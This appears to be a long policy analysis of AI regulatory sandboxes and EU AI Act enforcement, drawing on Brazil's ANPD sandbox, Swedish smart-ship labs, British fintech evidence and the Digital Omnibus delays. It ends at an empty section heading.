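The Datasphere Initiative counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide in January 2025, most of them national schemes in richer countries. The figure overstates the number of AI sandboxes because it includes broader schemes such as Kenya's, which tests many kinds of communications technology. It is also nearly two years old, and the AI Act has since given every EU country a reason to open a sandbox. The Act requires the AI Office to publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should provide a better figure for Europe.

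Porciuncula gives several reasons why trust in sandboxes can fail. People already worry about privacy, bias and jobs, so they are likely to view an AI trial with suspicion. Many regulators lack the expertise to understand the systems in detail, and the public may conclude that a sandbox gives harmful technology official cover. AI projects also tend to involve several authorities and data from countries with different laws. Sandboxes vary so much that outsiders cannot easily tell what to expect from a particular one, and some will assume that regulators treat its participants leniently.

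Her remedy is to build trust into each of the Datasphere Initiative's five phases:

| Phase | What the authority should do | For the wound software |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Define the problem and explain why ordinary regulation is not enough | Ask how reliably software must detect infection on every skin tone |
| Planning | Decide who takes part, including civil society groups | Bring in patients' groups and the medical-device regulator |
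| Implementation | Test clear hypotheses, protect data and manage risks | Test whether detection differs by skin tone |
| Communication and engagement | Report progress and explain decisions in plain language | Tell the public about the gap when the trial finds it |
| Evaluation and closure | Assess both the results and the sandbox itself | Give the firm an exit report and the public a final report |

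Communication runs through the whole project, although it appears fourth in the list.

This method requires more openness than the Act does. Under the Act, an exit report can be published only if both the firm and the authority agree, and a start-up looking for investors has little reason to publish a detection rate of 67%. The authority could still describe the problem in its annual report without naming the firm.

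It would be better to judge a sandbox by whether it finds faults like the one in the wound software, and whether firms then fix them. Porciuncula goes too far when she writes that a sandbox's true value lies in its ability to foster lasting trust, because a good publicity campaign could win trust for a careless trial.

### Favouritism, capture and uneven rules

The firms that an authority admits to its sandbox gain an advantage over those it turns away, because they get official advice, protection from fines and a report that can speed up their assessment. Suppose an authority has five officials for its sandbox, and each project takes half of one official's time for a year. It can supervise ten firms that year, so if 100 apply, it must turn away 90. EUSAiR's advice to consider applicants' funding and market potential could make this worse, since it favours firms that are already doing well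 and would have officials judge something they may know little about.

Defenders of sandboxes reply that the rest of the market also benefits from the lessons learned in them. In its guide *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, promises to share these lessons with all AI innovators. For this to work, authorities must publish how they interpreted the law as well as general advice. They can often do so without revealing trade secrets. For example, they could publish a rule that wound-assessment software must report its accuracy for each skin tone without disclosing how a start-up's product works.

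*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that perpetual experimentation makes the Act a less stable regulatory environment. Publishing interpretations would also partly address this concern. If advice stays private, the firms that receive it gain certainty while their competitors have to guess how the authority now interprets the Act. Published advice may still change, but every firm can see the changes.

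Another danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. An official who has spent a year helping a start-up improve its product may find it hard to order that product off the market. The Act adds to this pressure by directing authorities to support innovation when they use their discretion in sandbox projects. Authorities can suspend a test, but this is only a partial safeguard because a friendly regulator may never do so.

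An authority could assign different officials to the sandbox and to enforcement, but then the enforcers would learn less from the trials. Moving staff between the two jobs every few years would preserve some of that learning. Zandermann proposes rotation for his networks of outside experts. The civil society groups that Porciuncula wants to involve from the planning phase could also notice when officials treat a firm too leniently.

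Differences between countries are harder to deal with. The European Parliamentary Research Service expects that some authorities may have more resources than others, and warns that firms might choose less strict sandboxes. Article 58 could strengthen the incentive to do so, because it requires participation in any country's sandbox to have the same legal effects across the EU. A firm could then get its exit report from a lax authority and use it throughout the EU. Other countries' authorities could still investigate the product, but they would have to begin by giving the report some weight.

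Binding common rules are the best way to prevent lax sandboxes, and the Commission's implementing regulation is meant to provide them. The Omnibus widened the regulation's scope to cover how authorities govern sandboxes and how data protection authorities take part. The principles that member states agreed in December are weaker because they take the form of a recommendation, which cannot stop a country from running a lax sandbox. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's September proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, and thinks it could help build a shared European innovation culture. Joint sandboxes would do more than the principles to prevent laxity, since the countries sharing one would have to agree on how strict it should be.

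Strictness can also put firms off, because taking part is voluntary. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, lists attracting providers as one of three challenges, alongside capacity and coordination. A firm that only wants to try its product on real patients can use Article 60 instead, and the Omnibus has opened that route to makers of medical devices. The wound start-up would then have no exit report and no protection from fines, but it might start its trial sooner. The authority would see the testing plan and could inspect the trial, but it would probably learn much less about why the software fails on dark skin.

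## What regulators have learned from supervised trials

It is much easier to measure how a sandbox helps firms than what it teaches officials. Anyone can count the money a start-up raises or check whether it is still trading, but there is no such record of an official's judgement. Many of the people who write about that judgement were also involved in the trials.

### Money for British start-ups

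The best evidence on how sandboxes affect firms comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which admitted firms to its sandbox in batches. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses this to compare firms before and after they entered with firms that had not entered. Firms in the sandbox raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to patent inventions. The researchers think that investors learned more about a firm from its admission, and that admission lowered its regulatory costs.

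An investor may treat admission to a supervised trial as a sign that the regulator has examined the firm. Extra funding for admitted firms therefore doesn't show that officials learned anything or that customers got safer products.

The FCA's own review of the first year, published in 2017, is weaker evidence. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first batch continued towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after their tests. But the review had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway.

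Regulators pick promising firms, so comparing admitted firms with rejected ones can overstate a sandbox's effect. Suppose 100 start-ups apply. Half are strong, with an 80% chance of surviving three years, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. Officials admit 18 strong firms and 2 weak ones. Even if the sandbox has no effect, 76% of the admitted firms should survive, against 56% of the rejected ones, and a simple comparison would wrongly credit the sandbox with the 20-point difference. Staggered admission allows evaluators to compare early entrants with later ones, which removes much of this bias because officials chose both groups.

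Most sandboxes turn away the majority of applicants:

| Sandbox | Applied | Admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, first two batches | 146 | 50 | 34% |
| Norway's data protection authority, first round | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Britain's data protection regulator, 2019 trial phase | 64 | 10 | 16% |
| Brazil's central bank, first round | 52 | 7 | 13% |

In his paper for UNESCO, Lucas Costa dos Anjos, of Brazil's data protection authority, suggests that the last figure reflects the central bank's difficulty in turning the idea of a sandbox into a working one, as well as selective criteria. The comparison with Norway and Britain makes this doubtful. A low admission rate may only mean that many firms applied for a few places, or that many of the applications were poor.

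### Why officials resist

Anjos is more convincing on why a regulator's own staff might not want a sandbox. An official who approves an unusual trial has little to gain if it goes well, but may face personal liability or damage to her career if it goes badly. Anjos therefore treats caution as a rational response rather than mere obstruction.

Legal habits add to the difficulty. Civil servants learn to value certainty and follow established interpretations, and a sandbox often requires them to depart from both. At the central bank, he reports, legal opinions on sandbox applications repeatedly cited the limits of the bank's powers. Some officials also think the existing procedures are better because they reflect decades of experience. A sandbox also requires lawyers, engineers and supervisors to work together, although their departments normally work separately.

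Anjos wants legislators to give authorities explicit power to experiment and to protect officials who make decisions in good faith. The authority should then set up a dedicated unit with its own budget and train its staff continuously. It should also change how it judges their performance, so that a failed experiment does not count against them. The threat of liability also deters carelessness, and protecting officials weakens that deterrent. Anjos would partly make up for this with outside review and with criteria, fixed in advance, for stopping a trial.

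He calls this approach institutional experimentalism, which means using a sandbox to change the regulator as well as to test products. If the regulator doesn't change, he warns, a sandbox becomes a cure-all that a government adopts instead of reforming its agencies. The special arrangements end when the firms leave, and the authority is no more capable than before. It may be less capable if its staff have come to rely on the firms' technical judgements. Large companies may gain most because they can afford lawyers to navigate a sandbox.

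His evidence for the resistance is thin, consisting mainly of 2021 minutes from the central bank's sandbox committee and general research on organisations, with no survey of officials. The lawyers at his own agency, ANPD, seem to have been less of an obstacle. They reviewed the draft call for applicants in Advocacia-Geral da União's *Parecer n. 00034/2024/GAB/PFE/ANPD/PGF/AGU* (2024). According to ANPD (2025), they described the sandbox as a way to collect evidence for the agency's future rules on AI. This may support his remedy, since ANPD had the explicit legal power that he recommends. *Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, traces that power to a Brazilian law of 2021.

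Anjos concludes that Brazilian agencies that take the harder path come to understand new technology better. However, ANPD began tests in its AI sandbox in March 2026, four months after UNESCO published his paper, so he could not have based this conclusion on their results.

### ANPD's three companies

ANPD limited its sandbox to three participants over twenty months, which Anjos presents as a deliberate choice to supervise a few firms closely. It also rejected any applicant that did not propose ways to make algorithms more transparent. That condition suits the sandbox's purpose, but it excludes the firms that inspectors will find hardest to deal with, those that cannot or will not explain their systems.

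Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by August 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). By starting trials early, ANPD could learn what rules it needs while legislators debate the bill.

ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025* lists six firms that passed the selection. The top three were Metatext, Synapse and IA Greenworld, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox* records their selection on 14 October 2025. Prevvine narrowly missed third place, with 14.00 points to IA Greenworld's 14.10, but later replaced it. Metatext makes a security platform for AI agents, Synapse manages passenger flows on railways, and Prevvine builds a medical system on large language models.

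The tests run in six cycles. In each, the firm describes its system, a team from the University of São Paulo tests it, and the firm receives an opinion that guides the next cycle.

The first cycle consisted entirely of preparation, according to ANPD's first monitoring report, *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*. The university team needed three rounds of adjustments to connect Prevvine's system to HarpIA, an open-source tool for evaluating language models. Synapse had to arrange a secure connection to a dedicated machine. Metatext reduced its submission, and the team had still not decided how to test what remained. The improvements that ANPD listed at the end were mostly administrative, such as keeping documents on a shared platform instead of emailing them to the project's coordinator.

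Any authority planning a sandbox could use this to set a more realistic timetable. That is a modest result for a project that had already helped ANPD win an international award for leadership on responsible AI. ANPD mentioned the award in a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies before testing began.

### When outsiders did the marking

The second cycle produced a more substantial result, a score out of 100 for each firm on a framework built on UNESCO's recommendations. Human dignity and fundamental rights are together worth 20 points. Accountability, impact assessment, fairness and transparency are worth 15 each, and security and proportionality are worth 10 each. The firms first scored themselves, and specialists then checked their answers against documents and interviews.

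Prevvine had given itself a score of 89, but the university's reviewers gave it 60, according to Rijo (2026), in *Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100*. With only one firm and one set of reviewers, it is unclear how much of the 29-point gap came from the firm's optimism and how much from strict marking. Having two teams score the same firm separately would help to settle this. Still, the gap is large enough to worry anyone who relies on self-assessment, as the EU does for credit scoring. It also supports Anjos's warning about depending on firms' technical judgements.

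The reviewers also rejected Prevvine's claim that some of its data were anonymised. Data are anonymous only if nobody can reasonably link them back to a person. If a firm replaces each patient's name with a code and somebody keeps the key, the data are pseudonymised, and Brazil's data protection law still applies in full. Prevvine must show in the third cycle that its controls against re-identification work. ANPD could turn this finding into guidance for every firm that handles medical records.

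Synapse scored 45, below the framework's minimum of 50 for continuing, but ANPD let it continue on conditions. There is a good argument for this, because officials may learn more from a firm with problems than from one without. But if a firm can continue despite missing the minimum, the next firm learns little from that minimum about what it has to achieve. Anjos, who sits on the commission that oversees the sandbox, wants criteria for ending trials.

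Another problem is that the points are added together, so a medical system could score nothing for fairness and still reach 85 through high marks elsewhere. ANPD could prevent this by setting a minimum for each category.

The test planned for Prevvine's answers also has limits. Five doctors from different parts of Brazil were to write 30 prompts each, for a total of 150. If the system gives a dangerous answer once in 100 prompts, there is a 22% chance that none of the 150 would reveal it. If it does so once in 1,000, the chance is 86%. A test of this size can reveal common faults and show officials how doctors judge an answer, but it cannot establish that a medical system is safe.

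### Who did the learning

The University of São Paulo holds much of this knowledge. Its staff drafted the forms, ran the technical work and reviewed the scores, while ANPD approved the forms and attended many of the meetings. The team checking legal questions joined every meeting of the team testing the technology, because a technical problem may turn out to be a legal one, and this helped to spread the knowledge. But if the university withdrew, ANPD would probably struggle to repeat the tests.

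The agency is trying to change that by building an AI centre under Anjos, whose department grew from 17 people in April to 43 by September (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). The sandbox may have helped justify this expansion, but ANPD has been growing generally and now has about 500 staff, so the new posts are weak evidence of what the sandbox achieved.

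The people judging the sandbox also have professional ties to one another. Anjos co-wrote a conference paper (Oliveira, Veiga et al., 2025) with Cristina Godoy Oliveira, who coordinates the university's tests, and with João Pita Costa and Vasilka Sancin, the sandbox's international consultants. Pita Costa comes from an AI research centre linked to UNESCO, and the scoring framework is based on UNESCO's recommendations. None of this suggests bad faith, and the low scores count in the reviewers' favour. But people outside this group should evaluate the sandbox.

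Such an evaluation would need more results. The first two cycles took about four and a half months. At that pace, the other four would last until about the end of April 2027, although later cycles should need less preparation. TozziniFreire expects the sandbox to finish in December 2026. Lobato reported that ANPD would publish full results by the end of October, but it does not appear to have done so. The agency is already preparing a second sandbox for 2027, on technology for protecting children online. It would do well to publish what it learned from the first before it settles the design of the second.

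ANPD's priorities for 2026 and 2027 include 20 inspections of AI systems, which could show better than another monitoring report whether the sandbox has changed how the agency works. It will have done so if inspectors ask sharper questions about anonymisation because of Prevvine. But officials who can recognise a false claim about data also need to be able to finish a case against the firm that made it, and enforcement has so far lagged behind the agency's growth. Queiroz (2026) reported in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* that 78% of ANPD's sanction cases were unresolved when its first president left in November.

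### Two Swedish policy labs

Burden and Stenberg, of the research institute RISE, describe policy labs as a cheaper way to learn. They ran two labs about smart ships, in which AI takes over some of the crew's work. They set out to examine how maritime rules applied to the AI, not the AI itself.

The first lab ran from March 2021 to June 2022. It brought together the Swedish Transport Agency (which supervises shipping), the Swedish Maritime Administration, a public ferry operator, the technology firms ABB and Saab Kockums, and RISE. The participants met monthly, mostly online because of the pandemic, and analysed real plans for ferries with AI-assisted docking and for small unmanned boats. To protect trade secrets, they wrote up their conclusions using two invented cases.

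The regulators concluded that certification of the new ferries should combine the usual technical requirements with a safety case. An inspector can check each part of an ordinary ferry against a list, but the list may have no entry for software that helps to dock the ferry. The operator therefore has to argue, with evidence, that the vessel would stay safe if the software failed. The inspector still uses the list for everything it covers.

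The group also found that the national rules enforced by the Transport Agency do not cover boats under five metres long that carry no passengers, so an unmanned boat of that size has no certificate to show. If the police or the coast guard stopped one, its operator would have to show by other means that the boat could avoid collisions and pollution. The participants discovered this gap while trying out the agency's guidelines with mock-ups, which suggests that even a crude practical exercise can reveal problems that reading the rules does not.

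The second lab, from February 2023 to February 2025, put the guidance to use on the *MF Estelle*, a passenger ferry in Stockholm that already had its certificate. The ferry operator Torghatten and the start-up Zeabuz worked with Stockholm's port company, the ship classification society DNV and RISE. They carried out two trials:

- **Wireless steering:** they compared steering instructions sent to the engine room by wireless with instructions sent by cable. Some information was lost, but the signals contained enough repetition for this not to be critical.
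- **Remote operation:** they then operated the ferry from a control centre in Trondheim, Norway. Over the course of the trials, the partners came to see more value in reducing the crew or the skills needed on other vessels than in having a captain work from shore.

Burden and Stenberg give no figures for either trial, so readers cannot check how much information was lost or how close the loss came to being critical.

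The Transport Agency was not a partner in this second lab, mainly because it was short of staff. It did receive its first notifications of smart-ship trials, each with a safety case attached, and had to work out how to process them. RISE warned the agency in advance so that it could find people to do this. The agency gained a procedure it can reuse, but the case is awkward for the argument that authorities learn by joining in, because the agency could not spare anyone to join.

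Regulators learned a similar lesson about the law from Norway's data protection sandbox. In one of its first projects, the welfare agency NAV wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, to avoid calling them to unnecessary meetings. The project concluded that the law probably allowed NAV to use such a model, but that it was unclear whether NAV could legally train one on past claimants' records. NAV learned of this doubt before it had built much, and the data protection authority identified a question that other public bodies would also face.

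The trials in Sweden and Norway support a narrower claim than the one UNESCO's contributors make. Officials learned where rules were missing or unclear and decided how to handle a new kind of application, but they did not show that they could detect a faulty system. In the first Swedish lab, the authorities never had to use their supervisory powers. Burden and Stenberg consider this proper because they see the authority's role in such projects as guidance. They also accept that helping a firm can bias an authority in its favour. Their main remedy is openness, and the notifications and safety cases from the second lab are public.

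### Whether to buy equipment

Burden and Stenberg advise authorities not to invest in technical infrastructure until they have a concrete need for it. Developers usually have their own testing tools. Making them adapt their systems to an authority's tools takes time and money, and could exclude small firms. Zandermann's OBSERVE plan, with its data feeds from high-risk systems, would require much more equipment.

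The advice is sound for working out what a rule means, but risky when an authority has to decide whether a firm is telling the truth. If officials test a system with the developer's own tools, as Burden and Stenberg suggest for more sensitive questions, the developer controls what they see, which is acceptable in a voluntary project but not in an investigation.

Brazil's experience falls between the two. The university used an existing open-source tool and one dedicated machine, far less than OBSERVE would need, and even this set-up took up most of the first cycle. But the separate review that followed cut Prevvine's score by 29 points, largely through document checks and interviews. An authority with little money should probably pay for independent reviewers before a data feed. It could then buy monitoring equipment for questions that reviewers cannot answer from documents, such as whether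 a lender's approval rates have drifted.

### How to measure what officials learn

None of these trials tested officials before and after they took part. An authority could do this by giving officials a set of cases and asking them which systems break the law and what evidence they would demand. UNESCO's training sets already contain suitable cases. Experts who did not know which officials had worked in the sandbox would mark the answers.

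The authority would also have to test officials who had not taken part, because everyone may improve with experience. Suppose the sandbox staff's test scores rise from 50% to 70%, while their colleagues' scores rise from 50% to 62%. The sandbox then accounts for 8 points of the improvement, if the two groups were otherwise alike. They may not be, because the officials who volunteer are probably those most interested in technology. Assigning staff randomly would solve this, but few managers would agree to it.

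The other obstacle is the small number of officials. ANPD's second monitoring report lists eight commission members and three supervisors. If 11 sandbox officials and 11 colleagues each judged ten cases before and ten after, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points, even if every answer were independent, so an 8-point benefit would be impossible to tell from chance. Each group would need about 60 officials for that benefit to be twice the standard error. Several EU countries could reach that number together by giving their staff the same cases.

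## Build capacity or delay the duties?

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Nobody disputed this in the debate that followed. Some wanted to postpone firms' duties until the authorities and the technical standards were ready, and others wanted governments to get ready faster.

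### Missing authorities and small teams

By March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The list may have understated progress, since a country could choose its authorities before finishing the legislation, and some countries have probably caught up since. But in August, when the Act's transparency rules took effect, Denmark had still not named its national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Danes had a right to complain if they suspected that a chatbot was posing as a human, but no Danish authority was in place to receive their complaints.

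Staffing an authority costs much more than naming one. The Act requires each country's authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards and laws. A country with one expert in each field would need seven people before inspections began, whether it had two million inhabitants or eighty million.

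Governments must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' staff and money, but the Act does not require them to publish the reports, so comparable figures are scarce. The Dutch government set aside 1 million euros in 2023, rising to 3.6 million in 2026, for its data protection authority to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. If each official costs 120,000 euros a year including overheads, 3.6 million pays for 30 people. Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA, with 5 million euros to launch it. Slovenia, with about two million inhabitants, relies partly on its telecoms regulator, AKOS, whose *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains the Act's new dates to firms.

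At EU level, the Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

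Money is part of the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot fine anyone, started with 100 million pounds, more than double the AI Office's 46.5 million euros, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. EU law now requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on each year's budget.

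### The case for delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the bank BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". That November the Commission published its "Digital Omnibus" on AI, formally titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It proposed to postpone the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available, but no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring.

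In the final law, the European Union blames late standards and late national authorities for a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* makes a similar point, that firms need standards to turn legal requirements into working procedures.

Without standards, a bank preparing for August 2026 might have had to redo its documentation once the standards were published. Its competitors might have faced no inspection if their governments had not yet named an authority. Such uneven enforcement puts firms in well-organised countries at a disadvantage.

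The US government's objection is broader. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government still opposes international rules on innovation grounds. Its main tools at home remain voluntary guidance and testing. Its objection supports lighter duties whenever they take effect, so preparing authorities better would not resolve it. The objection has also become harder to reconcile with the government's own conduct, since in June 2026 it informally restricted the release of two companies' models.

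### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June 2026 in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and member states approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start, so a cautious firm had to prepare for the old date almost until it arrived.

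| Rule | Old date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one national sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's template for providers' monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027, and voluntary |
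| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| AI Office's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Legislators replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with fixed dates. Firms can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them. The template for monitoring plans is due three months before the duties for listed uses begin, which leaves a bank little time to use it.

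The Omnibus also lightens some duties permanently. All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before. Firms must still support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a particular level of it. Most of the Act no longer applies to AI in factory machinery, which falls under machinery law instead. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law by August 2028.

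### The case against delay

UNESCO's editors call supervision and innovation "mutually reinforcing pillars of a trustworthy digital future". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, similarly argues that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on, but neither she nor the editors give a measurement of the effect.

Civil society groups objected mainly on behalf of people assessed by high-risk systems. Signatories of Amnesty International's open letter "Safeguard the AI Act" included La Quadrature du Net, Panoptykon Foundation and Liberties. Europe's data protection regulators were more selective in January 2026, supporting simplification but worrying about postponing the high-risk rules. They asked legislators to keep the training duty and the public registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk after all. Legislators kept both in weaker form.

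The fictional lender illustrates how a delay can harm applicants. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications from group B every six months, and its approval rate for that group stays at 44% instead of returning to 54%. Over the 16 months of the delay, about 2,670 people from group B would apply, and the lender would refuse about 270 more of them than at the old rate. The Act would not have prevented all of these extra refusals, since the lender would have assessed itself and some refusals may be justified. Equality law also applies throughout, but a rejected applicant who wants to use it has to find the evidence. Under the postponed duties, the lender would have had to produce much of that evidence.

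A delay also helps only if authorities use the time. Most had already missed one deadline, and the Omnibus sets no minimum number of staff for December 2027. In October, Uuk described continuing criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and had too little money for the work.

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Firms had to start complying while officials learned, and an honest mistake cost them little. Even after that period, the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars. Brazil is building capacity first. Its ANPD has been hiring AI staff and running its sandbox while legislators still debate the main law.

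The EU could have followed Korea's approach to the duties that need no technical standard, such as registering a system and keeping records of how it behaves. Firms would have done the cheap preparatory work, and a new authority would at least have known which systems it was responsible for. Delaying the accuracy and robustness requirements was easier to justify, because without standards neither the bank nor an inspector would have had an agreed way to test whether a system met them.

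### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021 and concern the Commission's first draft of the Act. In a study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus about 71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposes pre-approval, then warned that a small firm using one high-risk system could pay up to 400,000 euros and lose 40% of its profit. It also predicted that the Act would cost Europe 31 billion euros over five years.

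The 400,000 figure is almost exactly the top estimate for a new quality management system plus one year's maintenance. Renda and two colleagues replied that this was a worst case, because many firms already have such a system and the cost does not recur with every product. Their reply is persuasive for banks, which already document and test their credit models for financial supervisors, but weaker for a start-up with eight employees.

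The cost per application depends heavily on how many applications a firm scores. At the top estimate, a firm would spend 330,000 + 5 × 71,400 = 687,000 euros over five years. A bank that scores 100,000 applications a year would pay about 1.40 euros per application. A start-up that scores 2,000 a year would pay about 69 euros, which could wipe out its margin on a small loan. Simplified quality management for small firms targets the biggest cost in these estimates. A sixteen-month delay saves about 95,000 euros in maintenance, but the firm still has to build the system.

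None of these figures comes from a firm that has complied with the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply, so both sides are relying on forecasts. The Commission could improve these forecasts by asking firms in national sandboxes to record how many hours they spend on each requirement.

### Does regulation slow innovation?

Evidence from other laws gives the opponents of regulation some support. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, the number of venture capital deals for technology firms in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the United States, according to Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021). Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps they studied in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps roughly halved.

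These effects are large, but the studies measure the losses to innovation and not the gains in privacy. Some of the apps that vanished may have existed mainly to collect data. The GDPR also applies to almost every firm that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act's heavier duties apply only to certain uses. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that a broad law can deter small new firms than that the AI Act will do so to the same extent.

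Exempting small firms can discourage them from innovating. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023) studied French labour rules that begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Firms just below the threshold innovated less, apparently because growth would bring new obligations, and they estimated that this lowered innovation across the economy by 5 to 6%. The Omnibus makes the increase in obligations more gradual by extending some relief, such as simplified documentation, to firms with up to about 750 employees. There is still a threshold, but at a size where firms can better afford lawyers.

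The most useful study for assessing UNESCO's claim is about medical devices in the United States. Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first firm to bring a new kind of device to the FDA waited 34% longer for approval than later entrants, or about seven more months. The novelty of the technology explained little of this difference. Waiting times fell substantially after the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Small firms were also less likely to go first, perhaps because they could least afford the wait.

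Stern's result supports both sides of the European debate. Firms suffered when nobody had written down what the regulator wanted, which supports the complaint about missing standards. Writing good guidelines also takes competent staff, which is a reason to build capacity. But UNESCO's editors state their claim too generally. Supervision probably helps innovation when authorities tell firms what they must do, and hinders it when firms have to guess. Zandermann's interpretative supervision would therefore help only if authorities promptly published each new interpretation.

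### What an authority can demand

Continuous supervision also needs legal powers. The Act gives authorities strong rights to ask for material, but no general right to the live feeds in Zandermann's plan. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Material from a high-risk system | Can a national authority get it? |
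|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes, in full, where relevant and necessary for its task |
| Data used to train, validate and test the system | Yes, on the same terms, including by remote access with security safeguards |
| Source code | Only on a reasoned request, if it needs the code to check the high-risk requirements and other tests have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
| Automatic logs of the system in use | On a reasoned request, if the provider controls them |
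| A continuous stream of results | No general right |

Article 74 covers the first three rows. It allows the authority remote access, through a software interface, to the data sets the provider used to develop the system, not to a feed of current decisions. From these data sets, the authority could learn how the fictional lender's model performed on past loans, but nothing about the people it turned down last week.

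The logs are closer to what Zandermann wants. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and firms must normally keep these logs for at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 for listed uses. An authority that suspects drift could ask for six months of logs and work out how decisions have changed. But an authority that demanded every provider's logs every month, without a particular reason, would be stretching a power meant for individual requests.

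Authorities can also test some products without the provider's cooperation. EU product safety law, which applies to AI systems under the Act, lets them obtain samples under a cover identity. An official can easily test a chatbot by opening an account and asking questions. To test a lender's system, officials might submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in a detail associated with ethnicity, such as a name. It is unclear whether the power covers such tests, so a government that wants them should authorize them in national law.

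The AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This could change what government experts see. In July, the UN's scientific panel on AI said they still mostly saw the test data that developers chose to share, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*.

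For the systems that companies build on their own models, the Omnibus lets the Office enter premises, copy records and order a company to preserve data. The Office can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company resists, or about 1.4 million euros a day for a company with an annual turnover of 10 billion euros. Penalties this large would shorten the negotiations over access that Zandermann expects, but they generally do not apply to banks' credit-scoring systems.

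Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, gained less. Under the amended Article 77, they must request a firm's documents from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the firm if necessary. If a country has not named that authority, its equality body cannot make these requests, though it keeps any powers it has under other laws.

### Precedents for a compulsory feed

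Legislators have required regular data from firms before. Many US mortgage lenders must report every application each year, including the applicant's race or ethnicity and the outcome, and the largest lenders must report quarterly. An American regulator could draw up the fictional lender's table from these reports. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict a user's content, for inclusion in a public database. Platforms must send these records without undue delay and leave out personal data.

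Both laws specify which firms report, what they report and how often. Zandermann wants to let supervisors add indicators without changing the regulations. That would be convenient but harder to defend in court. A law could set the purpose and limits, and let the authority choose indicators within them after consulting firms.

Authorities do not need to wait for such a law. The Commission's template for monitoring plans could include a few indicators for all lenders to calculate each quarter, using the same definitions. Providers would keep the results, and officials would request them when they had a reason. This would cost far less than live feeds and would make lenders comparable for the first time. However, the template is voluntary, so the worst lenders could ignore it.

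### Trade secrets and personal data

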